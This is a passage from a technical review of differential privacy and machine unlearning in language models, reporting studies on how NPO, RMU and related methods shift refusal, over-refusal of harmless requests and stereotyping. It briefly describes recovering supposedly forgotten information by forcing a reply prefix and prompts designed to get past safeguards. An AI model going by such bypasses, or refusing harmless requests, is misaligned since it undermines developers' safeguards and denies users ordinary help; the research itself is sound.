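A developer can also use DP to create synthetic preference data and then train on it in the ordinary way. According to Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, many earlier methods protected only the prompts or only people's choices. Their method protects the prompts, the replies and the choices.

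For each private example, the method converts the preferred and rejected replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. People with similar tastes should produce similar differences. For example, people who value short answers will tend to choose replies that differ from the rejected ones in the same way. The method then compresses the differences, sorts them into clusters and trains a simple reward model for each cluster, using DP at every stage.

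The synthetic examples start from public prompts, so the prompts use none of the privacy budget. A language model writes several replies to each prompt. The method then picks a cluster at random, favoring larger ones, and uses that cluster's reward model to choose the best and worst replies. If their rewards differ by less than about 0.5, it discards the example.

Gao and Yang fine-tuned Pythia, an open 2.8-billion-weight model, on the synthetic data at ε = 2. GPT-4o judged the models' replies to prompts from Anthropic-HH, a public collection of preferences for helpful and harmless replies. The model fine-tuned on synthetic data won 56.5% of comparisons, against 37.0% for a model fine-tuned on real data. The improvement probably comes from the method producing many more examples than the private dataset contains, and from a capable language model writing the replies. DP cannot explain it,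 since DP only removes information.

The win rate combines helpfulness and harmlessness, so it doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmful requests. A model could win more comparisons by answering ordinary questions more fully while refusing fewer harmful requests.

The method may also leave out minority views. It discards clusters with too few examples, because a small cluster would weaken the privacy guarantee or require more noise. If a small group of people objected to a kind of insult that most ignored, their preferences might be missing from the synthetic data. DP-SGD affects small groups similarly, but here the developer removes their examples before training the reward models.

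Developers can read synthetic data, unlike noisy weights. Before training any model, they can count how many examples prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, check which kinds of harmful request are missing, and add public prompts to fill the gaps. The DP guarantee still holds because none of these steps uses the private data again.

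## How unlearning changes refusal and stereotyping

Deletion requests usually arrive after a chatbot is finished, so unlearning changes weights that safety tuning has already shaped. Unlearning methods differ in their loss, the score that training minimizes, and this choice affects how much the model's behavior changes on text outside the forget set.

### Gradient ascent and the retain term

Let ℓ(x) be the model's ordinary training loss on a passage x, which is low when the model predicts the passage well. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training and makes this loss rise on the n_F passages of the forget set, by minimising

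L = −(1/n_F) × Σ ℓ(xᵢ).

This formula has no lowest value, so the training has no natural stopping point. Suppose the model gives "Lisbon" a probability of 90% after the words "Ana Petrov lives in". The push on that word is proportional to 1 minus its probability, which rises from 0.1 to 0.99 as the probability falls to 1%. Training therefore pushes hardest after the model has forgotten the fact. It also lowers the probability of "lives" and "in", which the model needs in many other sentences. Barez and colleagues note that gradient ascent on all the weights tends to disrupt unrelated knowledge along with its target.

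The usual repair is to add a retain term. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, tested two forms of it. Gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on n_R passages from the retain set:

L = −(1/n_F) × Σ ℓ(xᵢ) + (1/n_R) × Σ ℓ(xⱼ).

KL minimisation adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence on the retain set, which penalises the new model more the further its next-token predictions move from the original model's. Gradient difference allows those predictions to change as long as the model still predicts the retain set well. KL minimisation could therefore protect refusal if the developer put harmful requests in the retain set, but Wei and colleagues used only news articles.

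They also tested a method that replaces each answer in the forget set with a phrase such as "I don't know" and then trains the model in the ordinary way on these replacements and the retain set. This teaches the model a new kind of refusal, which can be shallow. In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) forced a model trained this way to begin its replies with "The answer is:", and much of the supposedly forgotten information came back.

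### Negative preference optimisation

NPO adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO) by treating the forget set as the rejected replies and leaving out the preferred ones. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to a passage in the forget set, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. So r starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets. NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

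(2/β) × log(1 + r^β),

where the setting β controls how soon the method eases off. The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β).

At the start w is 1, so the two methods are identical. As the model forgets the passage, w shrinks, whereas the multiplier under gradient ascent stays at 1. For a passage of 50 tokens with β = 0.1, w is 0.49 when the model gives each token 80% of its original probability, and 0.06 when it gives each token half. NPO therefore nearly stops changing the model once it has forgotten the passage, which should limit damage to the model's other abilities.

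Unlearning with NPO can change how a model handles unrelated text. Scholten and colleagues taught models 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors and then used NPO to remove a tenth of them, the forget set. They measured the probability of tokens in ordinary Wikipedia text that also occurred in the forget set. The NPO model gave these tokens a probability 0.12 lower on average than a model that had never seen the forget set, and some probabilities fell from nearly 1 to 0. A model that has to forget that John Doe is a carpenter may thus become less able to write "carpenter" in a story about someone else. NPO also made the right answers to forgotten questions so improbable that an attacker could often find them by picking the least likely option.

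Refusals are also made of ordinary words, so a shift like this could plausibly affect them, although the researchers did not test replies to harmful requests. Their proposed alternative, which trains the model on its own varied answers instead of on the private text, left the probabilities in the Wikipedia text centred on their old values. However, models trained this way often answered questions about the forgotten authors with false information, gibberish or generic refusals such as "There is no public information".

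### Representation misdirection

RMU works on a model's internal activations instead of its output. Let h(x) be the activations that the current model produces at a chosen layer for text x, and h₀(x) the activations that the original model produced. RMU minimises

‖h(x_F) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²,

averaged over tokens from the forget set (x_F) and the retain set (x_R). Here u is a random direction that the developer fixes at the start, c sets how far to push, and α sets how strongly to protect the retain set. The left-hand part drives the activations for forget-set text towards a meaningless point, and the right-hand part keeps the activations for retain-set text where they were.

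Barez and colleagues describe a well-known use of RMU that scrambled the eighth layer's activations for text about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They also cite evidence that much of RMU's effect comes from noise that the model adds when it meets hazardous text, rather than from any removal of knowledge. If so, there is a risk that harmless text will also trigger the noise.

### Damage that spreads beyond the forget set

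Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how damage from unlearning spreads. They built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, covering ten topics, and unlearned each set separately. After gradient ascent without a retain term, the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B was 5.2 times its starting value on the forget set, 3.8 times on other passages about the same topic and 2.4 times on passages about other topics.

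NPO was much milder, raising perplexity even on the forget set to at most 1.65 times its starting value. It also removed much less, so the two methods are hard to compare. A fair comparison would run both until they had removed the forget set equally well.

A model's perplexity can rise a lot while its accuracy on a knowledge test falls only a few points. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages and tested the Llama models that had gone through gradient ascent. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points for the forget set, 3.6 for passages on the same topic and 2.9 for passages on other topics.

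Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before any unlearning. The most predictive measures compared the forget set with the other text, such as how close they are in meaning. For gradient ascent on Llama, the best predictor explained about 71% of the variation in damage on a topic left out of the predictor's training. A developer could use such predictions to reject a risky forget set in advance, at least when the concern is lost knowledge.

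Changes in a model's internal features are a more reliable guide to which subjects unlearning damages than how related the subjects seem to people. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, used RMU to remove knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber attacks from three models, then compared the models' internal features before and after. They used the differences to predict which subjects in a general knowledge test the models had become worse at, and were right 92% to 98% of the time, compared with 47% for random guesses. GPT-4o did far worse when asked to pick the subjects that seemed related to the removed knowledge.

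Unlearning can also make a model less safe by removing knowledge it needs. Barez and colleagues point out that a model that no longer understands security vulnerabilities might fail to recognise and avoid them in a new setting. They also warn that damage can accumulate when a developer handles deletion requests one after another, because each round starts from a model the previous round has weakened.

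### How the cross-risk study worked

These experiments measured knowledge and word prediction, which may change without any change in refusal or stereotyping. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Defender to Devil?*, measured refusal and stereotyping themselves, and later expanded their study under the title *One Risk Down, Another Up*. The expanded version covers 32 models in two sets:

- In the controlled set, the researchers applied six techniques to each of three chat models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B), which gave 18 models. Two techniques aimed at safety, two at fairness and two, NPO and RMU, at privacy. The researchers kept a model only if the technique had reduced its target risk about as much as the original studies reported.
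- The released set contains 14 models that other researchers had already modified and published.

Each model received nine risk scores, where higher is worse. The three safety scores are the misuse rate, the share of harmless requests refused, and the toxicity of replies. The three stereotype scores are errors in recognising stereotypes, agreement with them, and the share of stereotyped questions the model does not refuse. The three privacy scores are disagreement with people's judgements about what is private, the share of requests for private information the model does not refuse, and leakage of real email addresses. For NPO and RMU, the safety and stereotype scores measure side effects.

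The researchers ran each modified model and its original five times on the same prompts, with matching random seeds. A paired t-test then compares the average difference between the two models with how much that difference varies from run to run:

t = d̄ / (s / √5),

where d̄ is the average difference and s its standard deviation. With five pairs, the result counts as significant when t is above about 2.8 or below −2.8. The researchers call a significant rise in a side-effect score a conflict and a significant fall a synergy.

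As in the DP comparison, the five runs differ only in the sampling of replies. Some tasks use no random sampling, so even a tiny change can be statistically significant. For instance, NPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's error rate in recognising stereotypes from 59.0% to 59.9%, and the researchers treat this as a weak conflict. The sizes of the changes therefore matter more than the number of significant ones.

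### Refusal after NPO and RMU

The table shows the safety scores for the controlled set. The first two measures are percentages.

| Measure | Version | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests not refused | Original | 37.1 | 46.8 | 19.0 |
| | NPO | 50.2 | 40.9 | 16.0 |
| | RMU | 34.0 | 47.0 | 19.2 |
| Harmless requests refused | Original | 39.6 | 37.1 | 47.8 |
| | NPO | 37.3 | 40.0 | 52.2 |
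| | RMU | 42.8 | 35.9 | 45.7 |
| Toxicity of replies | Original | 0.104 | 0.150 | 0.187 |
| | NPO | 0.124 | 0.163 | 0.212 |
| | RMU | 0.099 | 0.152 | 0.181 |

NPO raised the misuse rate of the smallest Llama model by 35%, or 131 more unrefused requests per thousand. It lowered the rate on the other two models by 12% and 16%, or 58 and 30 fewer per thousand. RMU changed the rate by 8% or less on every model, and its only sizeable change was a decrease.

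The apparent safety gains came with more refusals of harmless requests. NPO increased these refusals by 2.9 points on Llama 8B and 4.4 points on Gemma. On Llama 1B, RMU reduced the rate at which harmful requests got through by 3.1 points but increased refusals of harmless ones by 3.2 points. In these cases, unlearning seems to have made the models more likely to refuse in general, without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

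After unlearning with NPO, Llama 1B's refusals dropped mainly on harmful requests, which is what a developer would least want. Its refusals of harmless requests fell by only 2.3 points, so a general increase in willingness to answer does not explain the result.

NPO slightly increased toxicity on all three models, by between 0.013 and 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. Toxicity is the only score that moved in the same direction on all three. The two models whose misuse rate improved refused more often and also wrote somewhat more toxic text, though the misuse and toxicity tests use different prompts.

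### Stereotypes after NPO and RMU

The stereotype scores for the same models, in per cent, are just as mixed:

| Measure | Version | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with stereotypes | Original | 75.0 | 41.5 | 39.5 |
| | NPO | 57.8 | 43.5 | 44.6 |
| | RMU | 64.1 | 42.4 | 31.2 |
| Errors in recognising stereotypes | Original | 67.2 | 59.0 | 42.4 |
| | NPO | 67.2 | 59.9 | 41.4 |
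| | RMU | 65.9 | 58.5 | 42.5 |
| Stereotyped questions not refused | Original | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| | NPO | 15.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| | RMU | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The models' ability to recognise a stereotype changed by at most 1.3 points. Their agreement with stereotypes changed more, but in both directions. NPO lowered it by 17 points on Llama 1B and raised it by 2 and 5 points on the other two models. RMU lowered it by 11 points on Llama 1B and 8 points on Gemma, and left Llama 8B almost unchanged.

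Before unlearning, Llama 1B agreed with three-quarters of the stereotyped statements. Its agreement may have fallen because unlearning weakened either its stereotypes or a general tendency to agree with whatever it reads. Testing the model on neutral or false statements would help to separate the two explanations.

After NPO, the share of stereotyped questions that Llama 1B did not refuse also rose, from 2.1% to 15.0%. Because this score counts refusals and its questions come from the same source collection as some of the harmful requests, the rise probably reflects the same loss of refusal seen in the misuse rate. In this one model, refusal weakened while agreement with stereotypes fell, and a single "bias" score would have hidden these separate changes.

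Across all safety and stereotype scores, the two unlearning methods caused 11 significant harms and 12 significant benefits. On the stereotype scores alone, they caused five harms and six benefits in 15 comparisons. These counts exclude comparisons where the score starts near zero and barely moves, including some in the table's last three rows.

### Models that unlearned news articles

In the released set, the percentage increases after unlearning are larger. Four of the five privacy models were unlearned, and the fifth is the Llama-2 model fine-tuned with DP on court cases. But the four unlearned models were not made to protect personal data. Their names and training settings match those of the models that Wei and colleagues built to study copyright.

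Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B on CNN articles so that it would memorise them. They then unlearned 1,000 of the articles and used another 1,000 as the retain set. Because copyright does not protect facts, they aimed to stop the model from copying the articles while keeping the facts in them. By contrast, someone who asks a company to delete their home address wants the fact itself removed.

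The table combines the risk scores from Meng, Cong and colleagues with Wei and colleagues' scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. All columns except toxicity are percentages.

| Model | Harmful requests not refused | Harmless requests refused | Toxicity | Agreement with stereotypes | Stereotyped questions not refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2.4 | 10.5 | 0.190 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 35.3 |
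| Gradient ascent | 1.9 | 10.1 | 0.230 | 7.1 | 0.2 | 27.9 |
| Gradient difference | 4.7 | 21.5 | 0.243 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 15.8 |
| KL minimisation | 4.0 | 17.4 | 0.254 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 17.6 |
| "I don't know" | 10.2 | 14.9 | 0.146 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 33.1 |

Because the original model let so few harmful requests through, small rises look large in relative terms. The misuse rate rose by 67% after KL minimisation (16 more unrefused requests per thousand) and by more than 300% after "I don't know" training (78 more per thousand). All four models still refused at least about nine in ten harmful requests. Under the study's rule for low starting values, only the "I don't know" result counts towards its totals. Agreement with stereotypes rose by 44% after gradient difference, from 5.9% to 8.5%.

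The error rate for recognising stereotypes started much higher, at 59.6%, so the percentages are less misleading there. It rose to 64–65% in three of the models and was almost unchanged, at 59.2%, after gradient ascent.

The two models trained with gradient difference and KL minimisation refused fewer harmful requests and far more harmless ones, so they had become worse at telling the two apart. Their MMLU scores were below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that they often failed to produce a usable answer. Their scores on a conversation test fell from 4.7 to 1.5 out of 10. A loss of ability this large could by itself explain the changes in refusal and stereotyping.

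Surprisingly, methods with a retain term did more harm than gradient ascent without one. The training settings explain much of this. Wei and colleagues tried 25 combinations of learning rate and training length for each method and picked the one that reduced copying most while keeping at least 40% of the model's original score on questions about the news. The learning rate chosen for gradient ascent was half the one chosen for gradient difference. Gradient ascent also removed less. Its output resembled the original articles less than a randomly chosen rival's did 30% of the time, compared with 64% for gradient difference.

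The "I don't know" model needs a different explanation, since it kept most of its general knowledge. Its training used a learning rate more than ten times higher than the others and four passes through the data instead of one, so it may have lost some refusal, as models can after any heavy fine-tuning. Alternatively, it may have answered harmful requests with "I don't know", and the refusal classifier may not always have recognised this as a refusal. That would fit the fall in toxicity and in agreement with stereotypes, since a model that answers "I don't know" says little that is toxic and seldom agrees with anything.

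The study's first version covered only the released models, and its abstract stated that privacy defences "often impair safety and exacerbate bias". For unlearning, that conclusion rested on these four models, which all started from the same chatbot and forgot the same news articles. In the controlled set, unlearning often changed refusal and stereotyping, but it improved them about as often as it made them worse, with 12 benefits and 11 harms.

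### Unlearning harmful answers

Developers also use unlearning to make models safer, and this can change stereotyping too. A method called Safe Unlearning trains a model on a small set of harmful questions so that it stops giving harmful answers, even to prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Meng, Cong and colleagues tested two models that the method's inventors had released and three that they had trained themselves. The table gives the percentage of stereotyped statements that each model agreed with:

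| Model | Source | Before | After Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Released | 19.1 | 48.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | Released | 29.3 | 45.9 |
| Llama 1B | Controlled set | 75.0 | 62.2 |
| Llama 8B | Controlled set | 41.5 | 16.6 |
| Gemma 2B | Controlled set | 39.5 | 18.0 |

The same method greatly increased agreement with stereotypes in the released models and greatly reduced it in the others. These are the largest stereotype effects of any unlearning method in the study, and unlike in the news models, agreement was not near zero before unlearning. The two sets differ in both the original models and the training, so it is unclear which difference caused the opposite results.

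The Mistral result also shows that a refusal test can miss a change in stereotyping. The model refused every stereotyped question before and after unlearning, but its agreement with stereotyped statements more than doubled. Its error rate in recognising stereotypes also rose, from 49.4% to 67.2%.

RMU, which was designed to remove hazardous knowledge, had a much smaller effect. In a released version of the Zephyr model, agreement with stereotypes rose from 25.3% to 25.6%, and errors in recognising them rose from 45.3% to 47.2%.

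### Harmless fine-tuning as a control

Any further training can weaken refusal, so the researchers tested whether this explained the rise in misuse after NPO. They fine-tuned the original Llama 1B model on school maths problems, using the same learning rate, number of steps and batch size as the NPO training and broadly matching how it updated the weights. The maths model's misuse rate was 35.0%, 5.8% lower than the original's, while NPO had raised the rate by 35.2%. Fine-tuning of a similar size therefore does not explain the increase.

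This evidence is useful but covers only one unlearned model. The researchers ran three other controls, all for fairness techniques, and chose all four cases because the technique had made a risk worse. In one, a fairness technique raised Gemma's misuse rate by 56.3% and maths training raised it by 19.9%, so ordinary fine-tuning can account for part of an effect in some models.

Training on maths problems teaches a model to produce certain text, whereas NPO teaches it to avoid certain text, so the two could move the weights by different distances even with the same learning rate. Using NPO to unlearn something unrelated to people or danger, such as a set of recipes, would show whether the harm comes from what the model forgets or from the method.

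### The general knowledge check

The other control tests whether the techniques damaged the models' general ability. Across the 18 controlled models, the largest drop on MMLU was 2.4 points, from a fairness technique. NPO lowered the score by 1.5 points for Llama 1B, 0.9 for Llama 8B and 0.1 for Gemma. RMU lowered it by 1.1, 0.2 and 0.4 points, respectively. Unlike the released models that had unlearned the news, these models kept most of their general ability, so a collapse in that ability cannot explain their changes in refusal.

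Unlearning could still cause smaller damage. Su and colleagues cite earlier work showing that MMLU can miss damage from unlearning. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so the model only has to pick an answer. Because refusal depends on how the model begins a reply, a change in the probability of a few opening words could alter refusal without affecting its MMLU score.

To check that their tests did not overlap, the researchers compared 15.2 million pairs of prompts across the nine tests. They found no exact duplicates and no close matches between the safety, stereotype and privacy categories. They also looked for a cause inside the models, among neurons that affect two risks in opposite directions.

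## Unlearning applied after safety tuning or debiasing

If someone asks a company to delete their data from a chatbot, unlearning that data might undo some of the earlier work to make the chatbot safer or reduce its stereotypes.

Unlearning requests also keep arriving over time. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) simulates this with TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers trained two Llama models on the whole collection, then had them unlearn ten authors in five requests of two each. Scores on the remaining authors and on general facts fell further as requests accumulated, and collapsed under gradient ascent and "I don't know" training. These scores measure knowledge, so they don't show whether the models' refusals changed.

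### The regression rate

Meng, Chen and colleagues tested whether a later technique undoes an earlier one. They took a small and a large chat model from each of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and first fine-tuned all six on TOFU, so that each had something to forget. They then applied two techniques in a row, chosen from these six:

- **Safety tuning:** DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe replies, or adversarial training, which teaches the model to resist harmful requests whose internal representation a program has altered to get past its safeguards.
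- **Unlearning:** NPO or RMU, with TOFU authors as the forget set.
- **Debiasing:** stereotype unlearning, which makes the model forget stereotyped statements and retain their opposites, or weight subtraction, which finds the change in weights that makes a model more biased and moves the model the opposite way.

The two techniques always had different aims. That gives 24 ordered pairs, and 144 sequences across the six models.

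Let S₀ be the starting model's score on the risk that the first technique targets, S₁ the score after that technique, and S₂ the score after the later one. The regression rate is

R = (S₂ − S₁) / (S₀ − S₁).

This metric is the fraction of the first technique's risk reduction that the later technique reverses. A value of 0 means the full reduction remains, 1 means none remains, and a negative value means the later technique reduced the risk further.

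For example, DPO lowered the harmful-response rate of Llama-3.2-1B from 66.0% to 53.0%, a drop of 13.0 points. NPO then raised it to 58.9%, so R = 5.9 / 13.0 = 0.45. This increase amounts to about 24 more harmful answers on the 404 test prompts.

### Refusal after unlearning

The table gives the harmful-response rate, in per cent, for every sequence in which unlearning followed safety tuning:

| Stage | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
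|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 66.0 | 71.0 | 55.9 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 71.1 |
| After DPO | 53.0 | 51.5 | 42.8 | 26.7 | 42.3 | 55.5 |
| DPO, then NPO | 58.9 | 26.0 | 42.3 | 13.4 | 30.2 | 47.0 |
| DPO, then RMU | 66.3 | 50.5 | 34.2 | 24.8 | 40.1 | 49.0 |
| After adversarial training | 29.2 | 19.8 | 30.9 | 29.5 | 12.4 | 2.7 |
| Adversarial training, then NPO | 18.6 | 14.9 | 32.4 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 1.7 |
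| Adversarial training, then RMU | 26.5 | 20.5 | 27.2 | 32.2 | 11.9 | 1.2 |

Unlearning raised the harmful-response rate in 6 of the 24 runs and lowered it in the other 18. The same pair of techniques could have opposite effects on different models. For NPO after DPO, the regression rate was 0.45 on Llama 1B but −1.31 on Llama 8B, where NPO halved the harmful-response rate.

Many of the changes are small. With 404 prompts, two rates near 50% can differ by up to about seven points by chance. Allowing for this, only two of the increases look real: RMU after DPO on Llama 1B (13.3 points) and NPO after adversarial training on Qwen 1.5B (6.4 points, from a low starting rate). Six of the decreases also look real.

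Applying RMU after DPO on Llama 1B cancelled the safety tuning, which is a serious failure. The researchers call it a "catastrophic collapse" because the regression rate of 1.02 means the model ended up worse than it started, but the difference between 66.3% and 66.0% is only about one prompt.

The regression rate also depends heavily on how much the first technique achieved. NPO raised the harmful-response rate of Llama 1B by 5.9 points after DPO, and that of Qwen 1.5B by 6.4 points after adversarial training. The regression rates are 0.45 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, because DPO had improved the harmful-response rate by only 13.0 points and adversarial training had improved it by 49.5.

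Meng, Chen and colleagues report one trained model per sequence, so 6 in 24 is not an estimate of how often unlearning weakens refusal. The 24 runs are also not independent, because they start from only 12 safety-tuned models. If DPO happened to leave one of these models with unusually fragile refusal, both unlearning runs on it would be affected.

The lower rates also may not mean that the models became safer. The study did not test whether they refused harmless requests more often, which happened to two of the three chat models after Meng, Cong and colleagues applied NPO unlearning. Vaguer or more damaged text would also lower the rates. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test stayed within about three points of the starting models' scores, which rules out a general collapse but not vaguer or damaged text.

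The effect of unlearning may depend on both the model and its earlier safety tuning. Meng, Cong and colleagues found that NPO raised the misuse rate of Llama 1B and lowered that of Llama 8B and Gemma 2B. In the study by Meng, Chen and colleagues, NPO after DPO moved the harmful-response rate in the same directions, though Gemma 2B's fell by only half a point. But after adversarial training, NPO lowered the rate on Llama 1B and raised it slightly on Gemma 2B. RMU cancelled Llama 1B's safety tuning when applied after DPO. It slightly lowered the same model's harmful-response rate after adversarial training, and its misuse rate in the study by Meng, Cong and colleagues.

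### Stereotypes after unlearning

Debiasing was less durable. The next table gives the stereotype risk score in per cent, where 0 means that the model prefers stereotypes exactly half the time:

| Stage | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 31.2 | 36.1 | 14.9 | 18.3 | 27.0 | 29.4 |
| After stereotype unlearning | 8.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 6.5 |
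| Then NPO | 3.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 11.9 |
| Then RMU | 12.1 | 3.4 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 29.9 | 2.2 |
| After weight subtraction | 18.1 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Then NPO | 18.8 | 11.7 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| Then RMU | 14.7 | 8.7 | 9.9 | 13.7 | 13.0 | 8.6 |

Unlearning the authors raised the stereotype score in 13 of 24 runs (8 of 12 with RMU and 5 of 12 with NPO), though some of the rises were tiny. In 23 of the 24 runs, the model was still less biased than before debiasing.

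The exception is Qwen 1.5B, whose score went from 1.1 to 29.9 when RMU followed stereotype unlearning, possibly because this model had little to forget. Before any technique was applied, it reproduced only 19% of the author text in the researchers' leakage test, compared with 71% to nearly 100% for the other five models, and debiasing lowered this to 13%. *Confess What You Know* (2026) reports that unlearning becomes unstable and degrades a model's overall performance when the forget set does not match what the model has memorised. In its experiments, also on TOFU, some forget sets included authors that the model had never learned. Such a mismatch could explain the Qwen result but not the loss of refusal on Llama 1B, which still reproduced 71% of the author text when RMU began.

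The debiasing gains may have been fragile from the start. Both debiasing methods were trained on StereoSet examples and tested on the same benchmark, so the gains could be partly specific to it. Safety tuning raised the stereotype score in 18 of 24 runs, more often than unlearning did. Any later training may therefore bring some stereotyping back, even if it isn't meant to remove data.

Stereotype unlearning can also affect refusal. On Gemma 2B, it raised the harmful-response rate from 55.9% to 66.1% before the researchers applied anything else.

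### The reverse order

A company could instead unlearn first and then do its safety tuning or debiasing. The regression rate measures how much of the forgotten author data comes back afterward. The researchers gave the model the start of a passage and measured how much its continuation overlapped with the real one. Safety tuning increased the overlap in 10 of 24 runs and debiasing in 3 of 24, but the highest regression rate was 0.14. In that run, which used weight subtraction, the overlap on Llama 1B rose from 6.3% to 15.6%, compared with 70.7% before unlearning.

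Forgetting therefore survived later training fairly well. Meng, Chen and colleagues contrast this with earlier reports that ordinary fine-tuning can revive unlearned data, and suggest that narrow safety or fairness training is less likely to do so than training on broad tasks. This is encouraging for a company that wants to repeat its safety tuning after each deletion. However, the researchers tested only pairs of techniques, so nobody has measured what happens when a model goes through safety tuning, then unlearning, then more safety tuning.

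The researchers also argue that reversing the order can turn a severe conflict into a benefit. In their main example, DPO and RMU on Llama 1B, the regression rate is 1.02 when RMU comes last and −0.01 when it comes first. These two rates measure different things, since 1.02 is the share of the safety gain that was lost and −0.01 concerns the return of forgotten data. The researchers say the model that unlearned first does well on both measures, but they don't give its harmful-response rate, so the comparison cannot show which order leaves a model that refuses more reliably.

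A direct comparison would apply the two techniques in both orders and run the same test on each final model. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) did this for unlearning and knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a model. Using Llama-3 8B, they unlearned knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks and edited unrelated facts. When they unlearned with gradient difference, edit success differed between the two orders by 0.40 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the editing method. With RMU, another unlearning method, it differed by at most 0.01.

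Order can therefore matter a great deal for one unlearning method and hardly at all for another. RMU's stability with edited facts did not carry over to the safety tuning of Llama 1B. Kolbeinsson and colleagues did not test refusal or bias, but they also found that models with nearly identical MMLU scores could differ widely in how well they retained an earlier change, which is another reason not to rely on MMLU to detect lost refusals.

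### Why local unlearning depends on training history

There is also a mathematical reason to expect unlearning to give uneven results. Ideally, the unlearned model would exactly match a model retrained without the forget set, which researchers call retrain equivalence. Local methods, such as plain gradient ascent, use only gradients computed on the forget set. When a model was trained in several stages, the result of local unlearning depends on the order of those stages, so a local method that ignores the order cannot achieve retrain equivalence in general.

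The proof uses a linear model, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. Training has two stages, A and B. Each minimises the squared error on its own data, plus a penalty for moving the weights away from their values at the end of the previous stage. Training on A and then B gives weights θ_AB, and the opposite order gives θ_BA. If the data come from continuous random distributions, θ_AB and θ_BA differ with probability 1.

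Now take a forget set of k examples with inputs X and targets y. One step of gradient ascent with learning rate η changes the weights θ as follows:

θ ← θ + (2η/k) × Xᵀ(Xθ − y).

Apply the same step to both models and subtract one from the other. The targets cancel, and the gap Δ between the two sets of weights after t steps is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, where M = (2η/k) × XᵀX and I is the identity matrix.

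M widens the gap at every step in the directions that the forget set covers. If the gap in one such direction starts at 0.01 and M multiplies it by 1.1 at each step, it reaches 1.17 after 50 steps. The retrained model does not change, so the two unlearned models cannot both end up close to it. Using a separate retrained model for each order does not help, because the distance between the two retrained models is also fixed.

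The exponential growth depends on the model being linear and trained to minimise squared error, and language models meet neither condition. In this proof, gradient ascent's updates grow with the error, whereas NPO's updates shrink as the model forgets. The bound also takes effect only after the growth has continued for some number of steps, so the proof alone does not rule out a good match after brief unlearning.

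Experiments on language models are consistent with the theory. Researchers took five models with 1 to 14 billion weights and trained each in four stages: following instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school maths and refusing unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, placing the refusal stage first, second, third or last and keeping the other stages in the same order. They then unlearned the refusal examples with gradient ascent, NPO and a variant of NPO.

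The versions diverged within a few steps. After unlearning, the loss of accuracy on maths problems differed by as much as 20% between versions of the same model. Some versions of the Llama models with one and eight billion weights diverged even though their predictions were almost identical before unlearning. With one exception, the refusals were hardest to remove when the model had learned them last. Slower forgetting often came with less damage to other abilities, but at a high learning rate one model forgot slowest and also suffered the most damage.

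This could help explain why NPO and RMU had such different effects on the six models in the ordering study, since the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families have different training histories. But the models also differ in size and design, so these differences do not confirm the theory. The theory does not predict whether refusal will become weaker or stronger, and it does not cover RMU, which uses a retain set and so is not local. In the experiments, the researchers removed refusals on purpose, whereas a company deleting someone's address would lose them by accident.

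The finding about recent training raises a concern for ordinary deletion requests, because the personal data will often come from an early stage, such as pretraining, before safety tuning. If older material is quicker to unlearn and removing it does more damage, a developer who copies settings from experiments on freshly learned data could change the model more than necessary. The ordering study did not test this, because all six models learned about the authors shortly before safety tuning.

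Training history can affect whether unlearning one harmful answer also removes similar ones. The same researchers taught Llama-3.2-3B two differently worded harmful answers and a refusal for each of 40 unsafe prompts, in all six possible orders, and then unlearned one of the harmful wordings by gradient ascent. In the two orders where the model had learned that wording first, both harmful wordings became less likely than the refusal. In the other four, only the targeted wording did, so a test that used only that wording would have missed the other harmful answer.

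## When the people to be forgotten come mostly from one group

Unlearning experiments often pick the forget set at random, but real deletion requests come from people who choose to make them. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that wealthy and highly educated people are more likely to request deletion. A company that honours every request could therefore end up with training data that misrepresent some of the people its model serves. The studies that found mixed stereotype scores after NPO and RMU did not vary who was in the forget set, so they could not detect this problem.

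### What uneven deletion does to the data

Suppose a company has 1,000 records, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and 50 members of B ask for deletion. The company loses 5% of its records but half of those from B. If the 50 requests had come from people at random, B would have lost about five records.

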